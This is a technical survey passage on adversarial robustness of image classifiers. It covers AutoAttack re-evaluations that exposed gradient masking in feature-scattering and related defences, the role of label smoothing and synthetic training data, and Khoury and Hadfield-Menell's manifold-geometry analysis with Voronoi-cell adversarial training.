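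A second run of Auto-PGD replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, this loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is negative while the model is correct and positive once another class has the highest logit. For the logits 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so large logits cannot hide the gradient through rounding. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at one wrong class at a time and, on CIFAR-10, tries all nine.

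Of the other two attacks, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, instead of the highest loss within a fixed ball. Square Attack uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack. It can therefore succeed when misleading gradients cause the other three attacks to fail.

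AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds. A NeurIPS reviewer had asked Zhang and Wang to count the results of their repeated attacks the same way. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models that had no random component. For all but one, they found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

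### The re-evaluated CIFAR-10 models

Croce and Hein obtained these results at a budget of 8/255. The reported figures come from the original papers, which used different attacks.

| Training | Clean | Reported robust | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted ratio | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
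| Triplet, nearest negative | 86.21% | 50.03% | 49.65% | 47.44% | 56.98% | 47.41% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 66.88% | 36.45% |

Under stronger attacks, feature scattering's robust accuracy was 24 points lower than originally claimed and 7.4 points below that of standard adversarial training. Adversarial interpolation's was 32 points lower than claimed and 7.6 points below the standard model's. Both methods still have about three points more clean accuracy than the standard model, so they show the usual tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy rather than the improvement in both that they had seemed to offer.

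Most of the drop came from changing the loss and attacking each wrong class separately. On the feature-scattering model, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 64.42% with cross-entropy, 48.96% with the untargeted ratio loss and 37.29% with the targeted one. On the standard model, the three accuracies were within two percentage points of each other.

Although Square Attack has less information about the model because it doesn't use gradients, it did better than the cross-entropy attack on both feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. On the standard and triplet models, it did worse by seven to eight points, as expected. It lowered feature scattering's accuracy to 59.12%, below the published 60.6%. The second NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and Wang had asked for more gradient-free attacks because the one they added in their reply seemed weak.

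Croce and Hein did not test logit pairing, which Engstrom and colleagues and Mosbach and colleagues had already discredited in 2018.

The triplet loss did much better, losing only 2.6 points. Its lead over the standard model shrank from 4.8 points in the original test with 20 random starts to 3.4. Training that uses relations between samples can therefore produce robustness gains that mostly hold up under stronger attacks.

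### Warning signs before publication

The first NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and Wang's paper called their evaluation "suspect", and the SVHN results are a good reason to doubt it. When Zhang and Wang increased PGD from 20 to 100 steps, the accuracy of feature scattering fell from 62.9% to 52.0%, while that of standard adversarial training fell only from 47.9% to 46.0%. Since the 80 extra steps broke the feature scattering model on another 11% of the images, there is little reason to think that 100 steps are enough to measure its robustness.

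On CIFAR-10, the same increase in steps lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, which would have given little reason to doubt the robustness gains there. An attack can stop lowering accuracy because it has found the worst perturbation or because it is stuck.

Zhang and Wang also checked for gradient masking by testing their model on adversarial examples made on other networks. In the published version, the model kept 88.7% accuracy or more against examples made on an undefended network, and about 80% or more against examples made on a second network trained with feature scattering. Direct attacks lowered accuracy further, so the model passed the check. The later AutoAttack result shows that this check can miss masking. The undefended network is probably too different for its adversarial examples to transfer well, and the second network may have the same misleading gradients as the first.

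### How misleading are the gradients?

Gomes treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and tries to measure it without running attacks that take a lot of compute. Two of the five proposed metrics worked best. One is the cosine similarity between the perturbation from a single FGSM step and the perturbation from ten PGD steps. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the first gradient gives almost no information about where the loss is high. The other, PGD collinearity, is the average cosine similarity between the perturbations after consecutive PGD steps, which is low when the attack keeps changing direction.

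The remaining metrics are the length of the gradient, the error in approximating a logit linearly, and the agreement between the gradients at the image and at the nearest decision boundary. The agreement metric worked worst.

For comparison, the table below includes the robust self-training model of Carmon and colleagues and a model trained with FGSM that showed catastrophic overfitting, meaning it resisted only that one-step attack.

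| Model | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Robust self-training | 66.5% | 59.0% | 33.0% | 57.0% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| FGSM training, overfitted | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.06 |

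Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation fall between a sound defence and a complete failure on both similarity and linear prediction error. The other nine published defences that Gomes tested had similarities between 0.65 and 0.77. The two also differ from those nine in linear prediction error, which was 2.0 for feature scattering, 3.0 for adversarial interpolation and below 0.7 for the others.

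When the perturbation budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, the nine other defences lost between 26 and 34 points of accuracy under PGD, while feature scattering lost 6 and adversarial interpolation lost 3.5. The larger budget gives an attacker far more freedom, so such small drops suggest that PGD was not using it. Adversarial interpolation still had 4% accuracy under PGD with no limit on the perturbation, even though an attacker could then turn every image grey.

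These results agree with the AutoAttack figures but are not entirely independent of them. Gomes judged the metrics by how well they track the gap between accuracy under FGSM and under stronger attacks, and one of the metrics compares FGSM with PGD directly. All the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test images. The paper still contains drafting notes, including an expression of doubt beside the argument that a large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks is a sign of masking. The metrics are useful for spotting suspicious models, but they don't measure robustness.

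### Label smoothing as an explanation

Label smoothing, which Zhang and Wang set to 0.5, can produce high PGD scores by itself. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on unperturbed images with smoothing of 0.9. It had 74.83% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 51.24% for an adversarially trained model. Under a stronger attack, which restarts 20 times from points chosen to give varied logits, its accuracy fell to 0.15%, while the adversarially trained model still had 49.13%.

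The smoothed loss shows why such a network has unusual logits. Let Mᵢ = z_y − zᵢ be the margin of the correct class over class i. With K classes and smoothing α, the loss is

$$L=\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i\ne y}M_i+\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-M_i}\Big).$$

The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the margins grow. The first term rises with the margins, so it stops this growth. With ten classes and α = 0.5, the loss is lowest when all nine margins equal ln 11, or about 2.4. Fu and colleagues measured logits between about −0.3 and 2.2 at this setting, compared with −5 to 15 without smoothing. Training therefore limits the gap between the correct logit and the nine wrong ones, and also makes the wrong ones nearly equal.

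Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Imbalanced Gradients* how this can mislead an attack. A margin attack tries to raise the highest wrong logit and lower the correct one, and its gradient is the sum of a term for each. Suppose the input is a single number, and moving it to the right lowers the correct logit by 3 per unit and the wrong logit by 1. The attack moves right because the correct logit falls faster. If the correct logit soon levels off above the wrong one, the attack fails there, even though the wrong logit might rise steeply and overtake the correct one further to the left.

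On the feature-scattering model, raising the highest wrong logit alone was a stronger attack than using the full margin. Ma and colleagues built a new attack on this observation. Its first 20 steps use only one part of the margin, alternating between the two parts on successive restarts, and the next 80 use the whole margin. It reduced the model's accuracy from 69.35% under PGD to 42.16%. When they replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own versions, accuracy was 36.25%, only 0.4 points lower than with AutoAttack, so AutoAttack had already found nearly all the adversarial examples that this method can find.

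To test the role of label smoothing, Ma and colleagues trained networks with and without smoothing of 0.5:

| Training | PGD | Their attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Standard adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Standard adversarial, with smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing raised the PGD score of the adversarially trained model by 5.8 points without making it more robust. This supports the NeurIPS reviewer who asked Zhang and Wang to apply the same smoothing to standard adversarial training.

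Bilateral adversarial training, which attacks both the images and their labels, also uses softened labels, but it does not match images with each other. The robust accuracy of one of its models fell from a reported 58.6% to 29.35% under AutoAttack. Three methods with similar failures therefore all use softened labels, but not all of them use relations between samples.

However, smoothing alone cannot explain the gap of about 33 points between PGD and AutoAttack for feature scattering, because it added only 5.8 points to standard adversarial training under PGD. Ma and colleagues suggest that ordinary adversarial training limits the problem because its attacks move images towards particular wrong classes, which keeps the wrong logits from becoming uniform. Feature scattering does not aim at a wrong class, so it may offer less of this protection. That would not explain the similar gap for adversarial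 interpolation, which does move images towards other images.

### Single-step training as an explanation

Feature scattering also trains with only one attack step, which can cause severe masking. Catastrophic overfitting is the extreme case, and the FGSM model that suffered from it had no accuracy under PGD. Feature scattering, by contrast, did well under PGD but failed against targeted attacks and attacks that used other losses.

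One-step training does not always cause masking either. When FGSM training at 8/255 did not overfit, Gomes found 26.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 27.5% for PGD training. In speaker recognition, Pal and colleagues trained feature scattering with ten steps and still found accuracy about 21 points lower under CW than under PGD. Using a single attack step therefore does not explain the high PGD scores well, though it might still have reduced the model's robustness.

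### What remains of the idea

The main evidence that coupling the images in a batch helps is still the ablation in which transport matching beat identity matching under PGD and CW attacks. Both variants used the same smoothing and number of steps, so these settings alone cannot explain the difference. However, transport matching could have done better because its gradients misled the attacks more.

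The transport version scores 36.64% under AutoAttack, but nobody appears to have published AutoAttack results for the other variants. If identity matching also scored about 36%, the coupling would have added nothing. The coupling would still be valuable if identity matching scored 25%, even though the full method is worse than standard adversarial training. Checking this would take only a few training runs, each tested with AutoAttack.

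The advantage of the triplet loss is better established, but small compared with the effect of tuning. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) uses standard adversarial training and stops it before the model starts to overfit. Croce and Hein measured 53.42% for this model, six points more than for the triplet model, though with a wider network. A better-tuned baseline can therefore exceed the triplet result without using relations between samples. This comparison does not test whether triplets would improve that baseline.

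Several other methods are missing from the April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, including interpolated adversarial training, Sinkhorn adversarial training and Serbes and Baytaş's 2024 method. Their original results may hold up, but what happened with feature scattering is a good reason to wait for stronger tests.

### How generated images came to lead

In the same copy, feature scattering ranks 88th and adversarial interpolation ranks 89th out of 99 entries. The triplet method ranks 77th, and the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues ranks 79th. The top entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, uses 300 million synthetic images in training.

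Adversarial training overfits badly, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Uesato et al. and Carmon et al. showed in 2019 that additional photographs help even without human labels, but someone has to find suitable ones. A generative model trained on the existing images can instead produce as many new ones as needed. The classifier then trains on a mixture of real and generated images, using an ordinary per-image attack. RobustBench does not count the generated images as extra data.

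These entries show how the results developed. The first four use the same network design, with 70 layers and 16 times the basic width, while the last uses a larger network.

| Year | Synthetic images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

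*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, the 2023 entry, improved on the 2021 result with half as many generated images. It used a better diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. The quality of the generated images therefore seems to matter as well as their number, but the training recipes also differ in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of the images.

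On the network design that Zhang and Wang used, the 2023 method reached 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy with 20 million synthetic images, 2.5 and 30.7 points more than feature scattering. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), which changes the training loss, reached 67.73% robust accuracy with the same network design and number of synthetic images. Without synthetic images, it reached 57.09% on a somewhat deeper network. In this comparison, the new loss accounts for less than half a point of robust accuracy and the synthetic images for about ten.

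Even these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. One entry on the leaderboard, which adds a differential-equation layer to an existing robust network, has 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples transferred from the original network lowered its accuracy to 64.20%.

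## Why do balls around training points cover so little of the space near the data?

In the comparison above, extra images raised robust accuracy far more than a new loss did. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives a geometric reason why adversarial training might need so much data. An attacker can reach the whole tube of radius ε around the data manifold, but the balls around the training images may fill only a tiny part of it. In 2019, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell added a training method based on this argument.

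### The tube, the decision axis and the reach

In this argument, each class has its own manifold and its own tube. If a ball grows around a point until it touches the data, it usually touches one class first. The decision axis is the set of points where the ball touches two or more classes at once, so it runs halfway between the classes. The reach R is the shortest distance from the data to this axis. If ε is less than R, the tubes of different classes do not meet, and the axis is a decision boundary that classifies all the tubes correctly. For two parallel planes 2 apart, the axis is the plane halfway between them, and R is 1.

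The axis depends on the norm. For two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 3 in 3,072-dimensional space, the ℓ2 axis is the sphere of radius 2, at a distance of 1 from both. The formula in the 2018 paper puts parts of the ℓ∞ axis at a Euclidean distance of only about 0.05 from the inner sphere. A classifier with the best possible boundary against ℓ∞ attacks would therefore fail against very short ℓ2 perturbations, and no single boundary is best for both norms.

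### How densely each learner must sample the data

A training set is a δ-cover if every point of the manifold is within δ of a training sample, so a smaller δ means denser sampling. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare two learners. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives every point the label of the closest training sample. The ball-based learner is an idealised form of adversarial training, which is correct within a distance R of every training sample and may give any label elsewhere. Their sampling theorem guarantees that a learner classifies the whole tube correctly if

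$$\delta\le 2(R-\varepsilon)\ \text{ (nearest neighbour)},\qquad \delta\le R-\varepsilon\ \text{ (balls)}.$$

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. A point in the tube is at most ε from its own manifold, so it is at most ε + δ from some training sample of its own class. The manifolds of different classes are at least 2R apart, so it is at least 2R − ε from every sample of another class. The nearest-neighbour classifier is right if ε + δ ≤ 2R − ε. The ball-based learner is guaranteed to be right only if the point is inside a ball, which requires ε + δ ≤ R.

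### Two parallel planes

A factor of two in δ may look harmless, but the number of samples needed to cover a k-dimensional manifold grows like δ⁻ᵏ. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell work this out for two parallel, k-dimensional flat pieces at a distance of 2. On flat pieces, Pythagoras' theorem gives a sharper result than the triangle inequality. A point at height ε above its own plane is at most √(ε² + δ²) from the nearest sample of its class. Nearest neighbours need this to be at most 2 − ε, and balls need it to be at most 1, so the largest covering radii are

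$$\delta_{\text{nn}}=2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \delta_{\text{ball}}=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}.$$

For ε = 0.5, nearest neighbours tolerate a covering radius of about 1.41 and balls about 0.87. The ratio between the two training sets is approximately (1.41/0.87)ᵏ, or in general

$$\Big(\frac{4}{1+\varepsilon}\Big)^{k/2}\ge 2^{k/2}.$$

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell write this ratio as Ω(2^(k/2)), meaning that it grows at least as fast as 2^(k/2). With two-dimensional planes (k = 2), balls need 2.7 times as many samples. With k = 20, within the range Pope and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10, they need about 18,000 times as many.

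This ratio depends only on k and ε, not on the codimension. Nearest neighbours still needs many samples. In 20 dimensions, halving the covering radius takes about a million times as many samples for either learner, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem compares the two learners on data that are dense enough, which collections of photographs probably are not.

### How much of the tube the balls fill

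The codimension matters in a second theorem, about volume. Put a ball of radius ε around each of the |X| training samples. Provided that ε is small enough for the tube not to run into itself, the share of the tube's volume inside the balls is at most of the order of

$$\Big(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\Big)^{k/2}\frac{\varepsilon^k\,|X|}{\mathrm{vol}_k(\mathcal M)},$$

where vol_k(ℳ) is the length, area or higher-dimensional volume of the manifold. For a fixed training set, this goes to zero as the codimension d − k grows.

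If the data lie on a plane, a ball of radius 1 around a sample covers a disc of radius 1 on the plane itself. At distance h from the plane, the ball covers a disc of radius √(1 − h²), which shrinks to a point at h = 1. When there are hundreds of directions away from the plane, nearly all of the volume within distance 1 of it is close to the outer edge, where the discs are tiny, so the balls cover little of that volume.

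Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built a dataset called PLANES with two 20-by-20 squares that are 2 apart. The training set has 450 points on a regular grid, just dense enough for balls of radius 1 to cover the squares. Under the exact form of the bound, these balls fill at most 29% of the tube of radius 1 in codimension 10, and at most 0.7% in codimension 500. For a 20-dimensional flat piece in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10, also sampled on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover it, the bound is about 10⁻²⁰.

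A related theorem in the 2018 paper concerns the number of balls needed to cover the tube. In 3,072 dimensions, 225 balls of radius 1 cover one of the PLANES squares, but covering the tube around it takes more than 195,000. If the centres must lie on the square, no finite number is enough, because each point on the tube's outer surface is within distance 1 of only one point on the square, the one closest to it.

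### What do networks do outside the balls?

All of these results assume that the learner may give any label outside the balls, so they give no guarantee for uncovered points. A real network may still classify those points correctly, because it is a fairly smooth function with a limited number of parameters, and what it learns inside the balls also affects its predictions between them.

The PLANES experiments are a good test of how much this low coverage matters. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained small networks with PGD in balls of radius 1. The test points lie at the centres of the grid squares, exactly 1 from the closest training points, so any move off the plane takes them outside every ball. The normalised area under the curve, which is accuracy averaged over all perturbation budgets from zero to a chosen maximum, was 0.94 in codimension 10 and 0.87 in codimension 500. Robustness fell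 with codimension, as the theory predicts, and increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points helped only a little in high codimension. But a network that behaved arbitrarily in more than 99% of the tube should have scored much lower than 0.87.

The theory also only partly matches the results on photographs. It gives us reason to expect the large gap between training and test robustness in the model of Mądry and colleagues. But it does not guarantee any robustness on test images, and the model still resisted attack on nearly half of them. The coverage theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why adversarial training needs many images than for predicting how often the training fails.

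The 2018 paper also tested whether attacks leave the manifold, using a dataset of two concentric circles in a plane, with extra dimensions added. In codimension 1, 88% of one-step perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, a clear effect given that only 11% of random directions would be. The share in codimension 500 was 93%, but this is weaker evidence because more than 99.9% of random directions would pass the same test.

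### Voronoi cells as the allowed region

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to let the other training samples determine how far an attack may go. They replace the ball around x with its Voronoi cell:

$$\min_\theta\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathrm{Vor}(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{Vor}(x)=\{x':\|x-x'\|\le\|z-x'\|\ \text{for all other samples } z\}.$$

The cells of different samples do not overlap, and together they fill the space, including the whole tube. When the samples are dense, the cells are long in the directions that leave the manifold and short along it. The borders between cells of different classes form the decision boundary of the nearest-neighbour classifier, so training with these cells should need fewer samples, as that classifier does.

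With n training samples, each cell has n − 1 constraints, but few of them matter. For every image in a batch, the algorithm therefore does the following:

1. Find the 10 nearest training samples in each of the other classes, which gives 90 samples on a ten-class dataset.
2. Take a gradient step that raises the loss.
3. Check whether the new point is still closer to the original image than to any of these samples.
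4. If it is, keep the step and continue. If it is not, discard the step and stop.

In the ℓ2 norm the cells are convex, so the algorithm could project each step back into the cell, as PGD does. In the ℓ∞ norm the cells may not be convex, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the stopping rule instead. This rule can end the attack early, when moving along the cell's border would still increase the loss.

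Samples of the same class don't limit the region the algorithm uses, because crossing into the Voronoi cell of another sample of that class does not change the correct label. The region is therefore larger than the sample's own Voronoi cell, and may be unbounded on the side facing away from all other classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell present not having to choose ε as an advantage, but the number and size of the attack steps then determine how far the attack goes in the unbounded directions.

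### How well Voronoi training was tested

These are the normalised areas that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report:

| Dataset | Balls | Voronoi cells |
|---|---|---|
| PLANES, codimension 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| PLANES, codimension 500 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the Voronoi model had 76.3% accuracy and the model of Mądry and colleagues had 2.6%. However, Mądry and colleagues had trained theirs for a budget of 0.3, and up to that budget the two models performed almost identically. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also retrained the standard method for a budget of 0.4, and after 150 passes through the data its normalised area was 0.76. About two-thirds of the apparent advantage therefore came from the choice of budget. On CIFAR-10, the Voronoi model was less accurate on clean images and more accurate under large perturbations,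 and the two effects cancelled out.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used only two attacks, FGSM and the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM-style steps. Both follow the gradient of the classification loss. Feature scattering also looked strong against attacks that follow this gradient, until AutoAttack exposed its gradient masking. Nobody appears to have published a test of the Voronoi models with stronger attacks, so the MNIST result is unconfirmed.

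The 2019 experiments do not include another attack that was already available. The 2018 paper describes this attack, which uses relations between samples and no gradients. It moves an image towards each of the other test images in turn, stops at the edge of the ball and checks whether the prediction has changed. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, it lowered accuracy to 90.6%, close to the 88.79% reached by the best attack known at the time.

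### How far apart are the classes?

Every theorem so far requires the classes to be more than 2ε apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest such distance was 0.737 on MNIST, 0.212 on CIFAR-10, 0.180 on a subset of ImageNet and 0.094 on SVHN. The last two figures exclude a few examples from the ImageNet subset and three duplicate or very noisy examples out of 73,257 in SVHN. The usual budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, so even the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are nearly seven times that distance apart.

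Yang and colleagues prove that data with this property permit a perfect robust classifier. Suppose that any two points of different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let

$$f_i(x)=\frac1r\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\text{class } i),$$

and predict the class with the smallest value. At a data point of class y, the value for y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the point by at most r changes each value by at most 1, so the value for y stays at or below 1 and the others at or above 1. Up to a tie at exactly r, the prediction cannot change.

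Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in these datasets. But the classifier in their proof uses the distance to every point that the class could contain, and a training set includes only some of those points. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that even if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm may not be able to learn one from data. Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest this difficulty, since the three most robust methods they tested, including TRADES, had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap for two of them.

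If the nearest image of another class is at least 0.212 away, every point within 0.106 of a CIFAR-10 image is at least as close to that image as to any image of another class. In Voronoi training, the region that the constraints allow therefore contains the whole ball of radius 27/255, more than three times the usual budget. Even for an ambiguous image, the neighbours never make this region smaller than the standard ball.

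Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within 8/255 can already turn an image into something that people assign to another class. Distances between photographs in the dataset do not rule this out, because the attacked image need not resemble any photograph in it. Training on regions this large probably forces the model to keep the original label for more such images, which could explain the Voronoi model's lower clean accuracy.

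### Nearest neighbours as the ideal

*Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) uses the cells to measure robustness instead of for training. The attacker must stay inside both the sample's Voronoi cell and the ball of radius ε around it. Without the cell, a large ball may contain a clean sample of another class, and then no classifier can be both accurate and robust. The paper proves that, as ε grows without limit, the nearest-neighbour classifier is the most robust one possible on the training data, and that any equally robust classifier can differ from it only on the borders of the cells. The proof doesn't cover new data, so it shows which classifier scores best on this measure but not how to classify an unseen photograph.

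Nearest neighbours are less impressive on new data. The 2018 paper reports that on MNIST they kept 78% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 under attacks that reduced the model of Mądry and colleagues to 0%. That cannot be their true robust accuracy, since with pixel values from 0 to 1 a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every digit into the same uniform grey. The attacks were generated from the neural network, not from the nearest-neighbour classifier. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built an attack for nearest neighbours, which moves an image away from neighbours of its own class and towards those of others, it succeeded. Some of the resulting images began to look like the other digit, so some of the classifier's errors may be reasonable.

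The theory also assumes that the label of every point is certain. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, covers the case in which labels are uncertain even for the best possible classifier. According to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's summary, a vote among a small, fixed number of neighbours is not robust in this case, but a vote among on the order of √(dn log n) neighbours is robust, for n samples in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that expression is about 40,000 if we ignore constant factors, which is most of the training set. A vote among so many images would give little information about any one of them.

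### Weighting samples by their distance from the boundary

Another way to treat samples differently is to keep the same ball around each and change how much each one counts. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, on the grounds that an attack can flip them easily. It estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps needed to make the model misclassify it. The training loss is

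$$\frac1n\sum_i\omega_i\,L(\theta,x'_i,y_i),$$

where x′ᵢ is the attacked image, and the weight ωᵢ falls as the number of steps rises. The weights average 1, and they are all equal early in training, when the boundary is still unreliable. Unlike Voronoi cells, they depend on the model's current boundary and not on where the other samples lie.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the method on CIFAR-10 alone and attacked it with a slightly modified PGD. They multiplied the logits by 10 before computing the loss, which leaves every prediction unchanged.

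| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 86.62% | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| GAIRAT | 85.49% | 53.76% | 43.89% |

The scaling made the attack weaker against standard training and much stronger against GAIRAT. When each model is judged by its worse result, GAIRAT's lead of 7.0 points becomes a deficit of 2.8. In the masked model that Croce and Hein found, the logits were too large, and dividing them made the attack work again. GAIRAT seems to have the opposite problem. Images far from the boundary get little weight in training, so the model has less reason to separate their logits widely. The ordinary loss then probably spreads the attack over all nine wrong classes, and scaling concentrates it on the most promising one.

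Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 200 hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so this common check would not have revealed the weakness. Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on this model. A version trained with extra images had an accuracy of 59% under AutoAttack, but the extra images alone could account for much of that. The GAIRAT paper states that the method defends well against PGD but not equally well against all attacks.

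### Dimension and robustness in recent theory

In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's analysis, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with k, the dimension of the data. An older result by Amsaleg and colleagues, as *GradID* (2025) summarises it, similarly shows that the margin protecting a sample shrinks as the intrinsic dimension around it grows.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) assigns each point of the data manifold an escape energy, the smallest perturbation that takes it across the decision boundary. The theory treats how much of the data has a low escape energy separately from whether a particular attack can find a perturbation that crosses the boundary. This is the same as the distinction between true robust accuracy and accuracy under PGD. Huang describes the theory as structural rather than algorithmic, and it does not include a training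 method.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate the dimension of the region that a network assigns to a class. They start from random noise, change it until the network gives a chosen class a probability above 0.9, and repeat this to collect many images. They then estimate the dimension from how the variance of these images is distributed over directions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. Most of the collected images look like noise to a person.

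If a class region extends in nearly every direction, any image is likely to be close to it. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, Salvatore and colleagues calculate that the expected squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises from low to full. They tested 18 networks and found that more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, though the most robust ones still had about 250 dimensions by the same measure. The coverage theorem shows only that training leaves most of the tube unconstrained. These tests add evidence of how networks behave far from the data, where adversarial training evidently restrains them too.

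The correlation does not establish that lower dimension causes robustness. For any continuous network, the set of images with a probability above 0.9 has the full 3,072 dimensions unless it is empty, so the estimates measure how the collected images are spread out rather than the set's actual dimension. The threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which give the images they classify correctly a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7, while ordinary networks often give real images 0.95 or more. It therefore selects a more extreme set of images from a robust network, and this alone could lower the network's estimated dimension.

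## Should training examples stay on the data manifold or leave it?

In Voronoi training, the allowed region extends furthest in directions that leave the data manifold. Other methods move training examples along the manifold, so that a perturbed photograph of a cat is still a plausible photograph of a cat. This can improve clean accuracy but gives almost no protection against norm-bounded attacks. That protection requires examples that leave the manifold, so several methods try to combine both kinds of perturbation.

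### Estimating the manifold

The manifold of photographs has no known equation, so these methods estimate it, most commonly with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, its latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. If the code has 128 entries, the decoder's possible outputs form a surface of at most 128 dimensions, which serves as the estimated manifold. The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) also produces images from codes, but a GAN usually has no encoder, so finding the code for a given image requires a separate search.

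A decoder also gives the tangent space. Slightly changing one entry of the code z moves the decoded image in some direction, and the directions for all the entries span the tangent space. They are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian J, the table of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every entry of z. In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, Yi, Lai and Li (2026) vary one entry at a time, decode the results and take the direction in which the decoded images differ most, which avoids computing derivatives.

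Simpler estimates use the training images directly, for instance the flat space spanned by the differences between an image and its nearest neighbours. Spectral methods instead link each pair of training images with a weight that falls as the distance between them grows. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix that change most slowly between neighbouring images act as coordinates on the manifold.

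*On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (Mahler, Berry and colleagues, 2023) uses such coordinates to map any image to approximately the nearest point on the manifold. It also finds tangent directions that vary smoothly over the whole dataset. On a noisy circle, these directions followed the circle even where estimates from nearest neighbours did not. The technique, called diffusion maps, is unrelated to the diffusion models that generate images.

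### Splitting a perturbation into two parts

Let the columns of a matrix A be the tangent vectors at an image. A perturbation δ then splits into a tangent part and a normal part:

$$\delta_T=A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}\delta,\qquad \delta_N=\delta-\delta_T.$$

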